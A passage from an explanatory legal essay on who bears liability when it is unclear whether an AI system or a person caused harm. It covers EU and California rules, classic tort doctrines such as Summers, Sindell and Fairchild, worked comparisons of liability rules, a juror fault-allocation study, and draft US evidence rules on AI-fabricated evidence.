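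The applicant would still have had to prove that the AI's output caused the loss. If the bank said that an employee had refused the loan without looking at the AI's score, the presumption would not have helped. When no one could show whether AI made the error, the most useful part of the proposal was probably its rule on evidence, which would have let a court order disclosure about a high-risk AI system merely suspected of causing the damage, even before the injured person had sued. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

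In California, by contrast, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has since 1 January 2026 barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

| Rule | Help for the injured person | What the person still has to prove |
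|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | No need to prove fault, and presumptions of defect and causation | That a particular product was involved, and a covered kind of damage |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | A presumed link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output | That the AI's output caused the damage |
| California's section 1714.46 | The defendant cannot blame an autonomous AI | All the usual parts of the claim |

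A clinic in California could not defend itself by blaming the AI for an error. It could still dispute that the AI made the error, which is the more useful argument when nobody kept a log.

### Older answers to an unknown cause

Courts have long dealt with victims who could prove that they were injured but not who or what injured them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general law of this kind can handle AI, and that laws written for one technology go out of date and favour large companies. Four older doctrines provide a good test of this view. They work differently when the question is whether a person or a machine in one firm made the error than when it is which of several AI systems did.

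In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters shot at a quail in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the pellet. It reasoned that both had been careless towards the victim, and that defendants in such cases are usually better able than the victim to explain what happened.

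The reasoning applies only if every possible culprit did something wrong. If the dosing software was defective but the nurse was careful, or the reverse, one of them did nothing wrong, like a hunter who never fired. Listing several chatbots the nurse might have asked doesn't help either, because most of them might have given the right dose. The reasoning would fit a man who asked two chatbots whether he could mix two cleaning products, received the same dangerous answer from both, and cannot remember which one he relied on.

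*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. A woman blamed her tumour on her mother's use of DES, but as many as 200 companies had made the drug and she could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took. The judges reasoned that the companies could bear the cost better than an innocent victim, and that liability would encourage them to make safer products.

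The woman in *Sindell* said she knew that her mother had taken DES. The doctrine therefore might help a victim who knows that AI was involved but not which system, but it doesn't help one who is unsure whether AI was involved. It also assumes that all the products were equally dangerous, which is false of AI systems. Suppose one chatbot has 50% of the market and gives wrong doses in 1% of answers, while another has 10% of the market and gives wrong doses in 10%. The smaller one produces two-thirds of the wrong answers, but dividing damages between the two by market share would assign it only a sixth. A court would have to weight each share by an error rate, which can change whenever a company updates its model.

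In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords decided the cases of workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Medical science could not show which exposure had caused the disease. The judges held an employer liable if its breach had materially increased the risk. Otherwise an employer could escape liability merely because others had broken the same duty. In 2006, the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma a few months later.

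The doctrine fits the case of the nurse and the software poorly, because English judges have been reluctant to apply it when the possible causes work in different ways. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, which was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible. A case against several makers whose careless testing led to the same kind of error would be closer to *Fairchild*. Even then, a court could object that an ordinary log would have shown the cause, so the uncertainty did not come from the limits of science.

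The oldest doctrine fits medical cases best. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a passer-by in Liverpool. The court inferred carelessness from the accident itself, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone in charge is careless, so the victim did not have to show who had done what. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the idea to a patient in California who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The doctors and nurses in charge of him while he was unconscious had to explain what had happened.

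A tenfold overdose is a similar event, and the clinic controls both the nurse and the software. But AI can weaken the inference that somebody was careless. Barrels rarely fall when everybody takes care, but AI systems sometimes make mistakes even when their makers and users have been careful. A clinic that had tested the software and required a second person to check each dose might rebut the inference. The doctrine hardly applies when the error could have come from any of several companies' chatbots, because no single company controlled them all.

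So Dickinson is partly right. General law already has a good tool for an accident inside one firm, one that works whether a person or a machine was to blame. Courts would have much more trouble with a loss that may have come from any of several AI systems.

### One loss under three rules

Suppose that no presumption applies and the evidence in the patient's case supports three explanations. There is a 40% chance that the software recommended the wrong dose and is defective, a 30% chance that the nurse was careless, and a 30% chance that the nurse made a mistake that a careful person could also have made. A court might estimate these probabilities of causation from error rates.

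| Rule | Software maker pays | Clinic pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, at more than 50% | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Proportional to probability | €40,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Operator pays | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |

Under the ordinary rule, the patient loses against both defendants, although there is a 70% chance that one of them should pay. Proportional liability compensates her for part of her loss in every case. English courts have generally refused to apply it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing a cancer had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing because he would probably not have recovered anyway. In 2008, Massachusetts accepted claims for lost chances in medical cases. Under an operator-pays rule, the firm that provides the service compensates the customer whatever the source of the error,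 and can then try to recover the money from the software's maker.

The three rules also give the companies different reasons to prevent errors. Take 100 such patients, whose losses total €10 million, and assume the percentages match what happened. The software then injured 40 patients, who lost €4 million. Suppose the maker could halve these errors by spending €1 million, preventing 20 injuries and €2 million in losses.

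Under the all-or-nothing rule the maker pays nothing, so it has no financial reason to fix the software. If the software's share were 60% instead, the maker would pay for all 100 injuries, including 40 that it had not caused. Proportional liability would give the maker more reason to fix the software, but only if courts notice the improvement. If they do, the maker's bill would fall from €4 million to €2 million after the fix. If they kept using the old figure of 40%, the maker would still owe 40% of the remaining €8 million, or €3.2 million, and would save only €800,000, which is less than the fix would cost.

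Under the operator-pays rule, the fix would save clinics €2 million, so they would have reason to pay the maker for it or switch to a safer product. They could also add a second check before each injection, which would also catch the nurses' mistakes. But a small clinic may see only one case in ten years. It has little bargaining power and no good way to tell which software is safer.

The rules differ most in how they affect record-keeping. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the clinics and the maker pay nothing while the origin of the errors stays unknown. Perfect logs would let 70 of the 100 patients prove their cases, which would cost the clinics and the maker €7 million. A court can reduce the advantage of having no logs by drawing an adverse inference from a missing log. Under proportional liability, the clinics and the maker pay €7 million in total with or without logs. An operator who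 pays first has a strong reason to keep logs, because it needs them to recover the €4 million from the maker.

Of the three, the operator-pays rule seems best for services that a firm provides to the public, as long as the firm can insure itself. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Traynor argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. A hospital or a bank can do the same. The drawback is that firms would also pay for mistakes that a careful person could have made, which account for €3 million of the €10 million in this example.

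Strict liability has to cover human and AI errors alike. If the clinic were strictly liable only for AI errors, it would say that the nurse made this one, and the patient would again have to prove that AI did. Mukherjee and Chang's principle of "functional equivalence" avoids this problem by treating human and AI contributions alike when no one can separate them.

If the operator pays first, somebody still has to divide the cost among the companies behind the AI. Colorado's 2026 AI law does this for some discrimination claims according to the relative fault of developers and deployers, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes five layers of human decisions behind every AI output, from choosing what the system optimises to supervising it after release. He would hold each contributor responsible according to how specific its intention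 was and how foreseeable the harm was. He concedes that existing law does not settle the shares when many contributors build one system. His method also helps only after somebody has established that the error came from an AI.

### Where blame goes when jurors cannot blame the AI

California's bar on blaming an autonomous AI raises the question of whom juries will blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar question with 199 Americans recruited online. Each read two of four short stories in which generative AI played a part in an accidental harm. In one, an AI system leaked an unpublished manuscript that an editor had given it. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that offered the AI (the "deployer") and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault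 again.

About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so in 97 answers, and the researchers tracked how that fault was reassigned. In 71 of the 97 (73%), the deployer did not take on all of it, and the share of the victim, the user or both went up.

Three participants who started from the same division for the leaked manuscript ended up in different places.

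| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, victim and user gain most | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In states that simply deduct the victim's share, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 under the first of these second answers and $75,000 under the last. If the user has no money and each defendant pays only its own share, the victim would receive $55,000 from the deployer under the first answer and $30,000 under the last.

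The figure of 73% depends on the view that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault. Many participants only scaled up the remaining shares, which is how American courts often divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. By that standard, fault moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some of this shift may also be noise. People who divide fault twice rarely give identical numbers, and the study had no comparison group that answered again without the instruction about the AI. Participants also worked alone, whereas real jurors discuss the case with each other.

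In all four stories, AI was clearly involved. When the origin of an error is unknown, jurors would also have to decide whether AI was involved at all, and they may assign even more of the fault to a human user whose actions they can picture. This is only a guess, since the researchers did not test it.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them, so a user's inability to pay would no longer reduce what the victim receives. In the last row of the table, the victim would get $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. The proposal would not help when fault shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

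Under such a rule, jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company to make it pay for everything. The researchers tested this by explaining to some participants how various rules turn percentages of fault into money. Participants mostly left their findings alone, and only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid. Some of those 10 were suspiciously exact, such as a victim's share of fault that fell from 50% to 49% when 50% would have barred any payment.

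### Evidence that may itself be a fake

The patient might also have a photograph of the clinic's screen that shows the software recommending the wrong dose. The software's maker could reply that she made the picture with an image generator. It would then be unclear whether AI made the photograph, as well as whether it made the error.

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs American federal courts, she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photograph is genuine. Her sworn statement that she took it would normally do, and the jury would decide whether to believe her. The judges' advisory committee on evidence has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), that would work in two steps:

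1. The party that alleges an AI fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that AI fabricated the item. Pointing out that anyone can make a fake photograph is not enough.
2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

Suppose the challenger meets the first requirement, and the judge sees a 45% chance that the photograph is genuine. Today the judge would probably let the jury see it, since reasonable people could disagree. Under the draft rule the judge would exclude it, so the remaining doubt would count against the patient. The first requirement protects her from a baseless accusation, but not from a plausible one that she cannot disprove. Keeping the original file could help her, since its metadata might show when and how she took the picture.

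The draft is not in force. In May 2025, the committee decided to hold it in reserve without publishing it for comment, partly because courts had seen few disputes over AI fakes. The committee did publish a related proposal, Rule 707, for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. A party offering an AI detector's score without an expert would then have to show that the method is reliable and suits the text in question. Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest under the usual timetable for federal rules.
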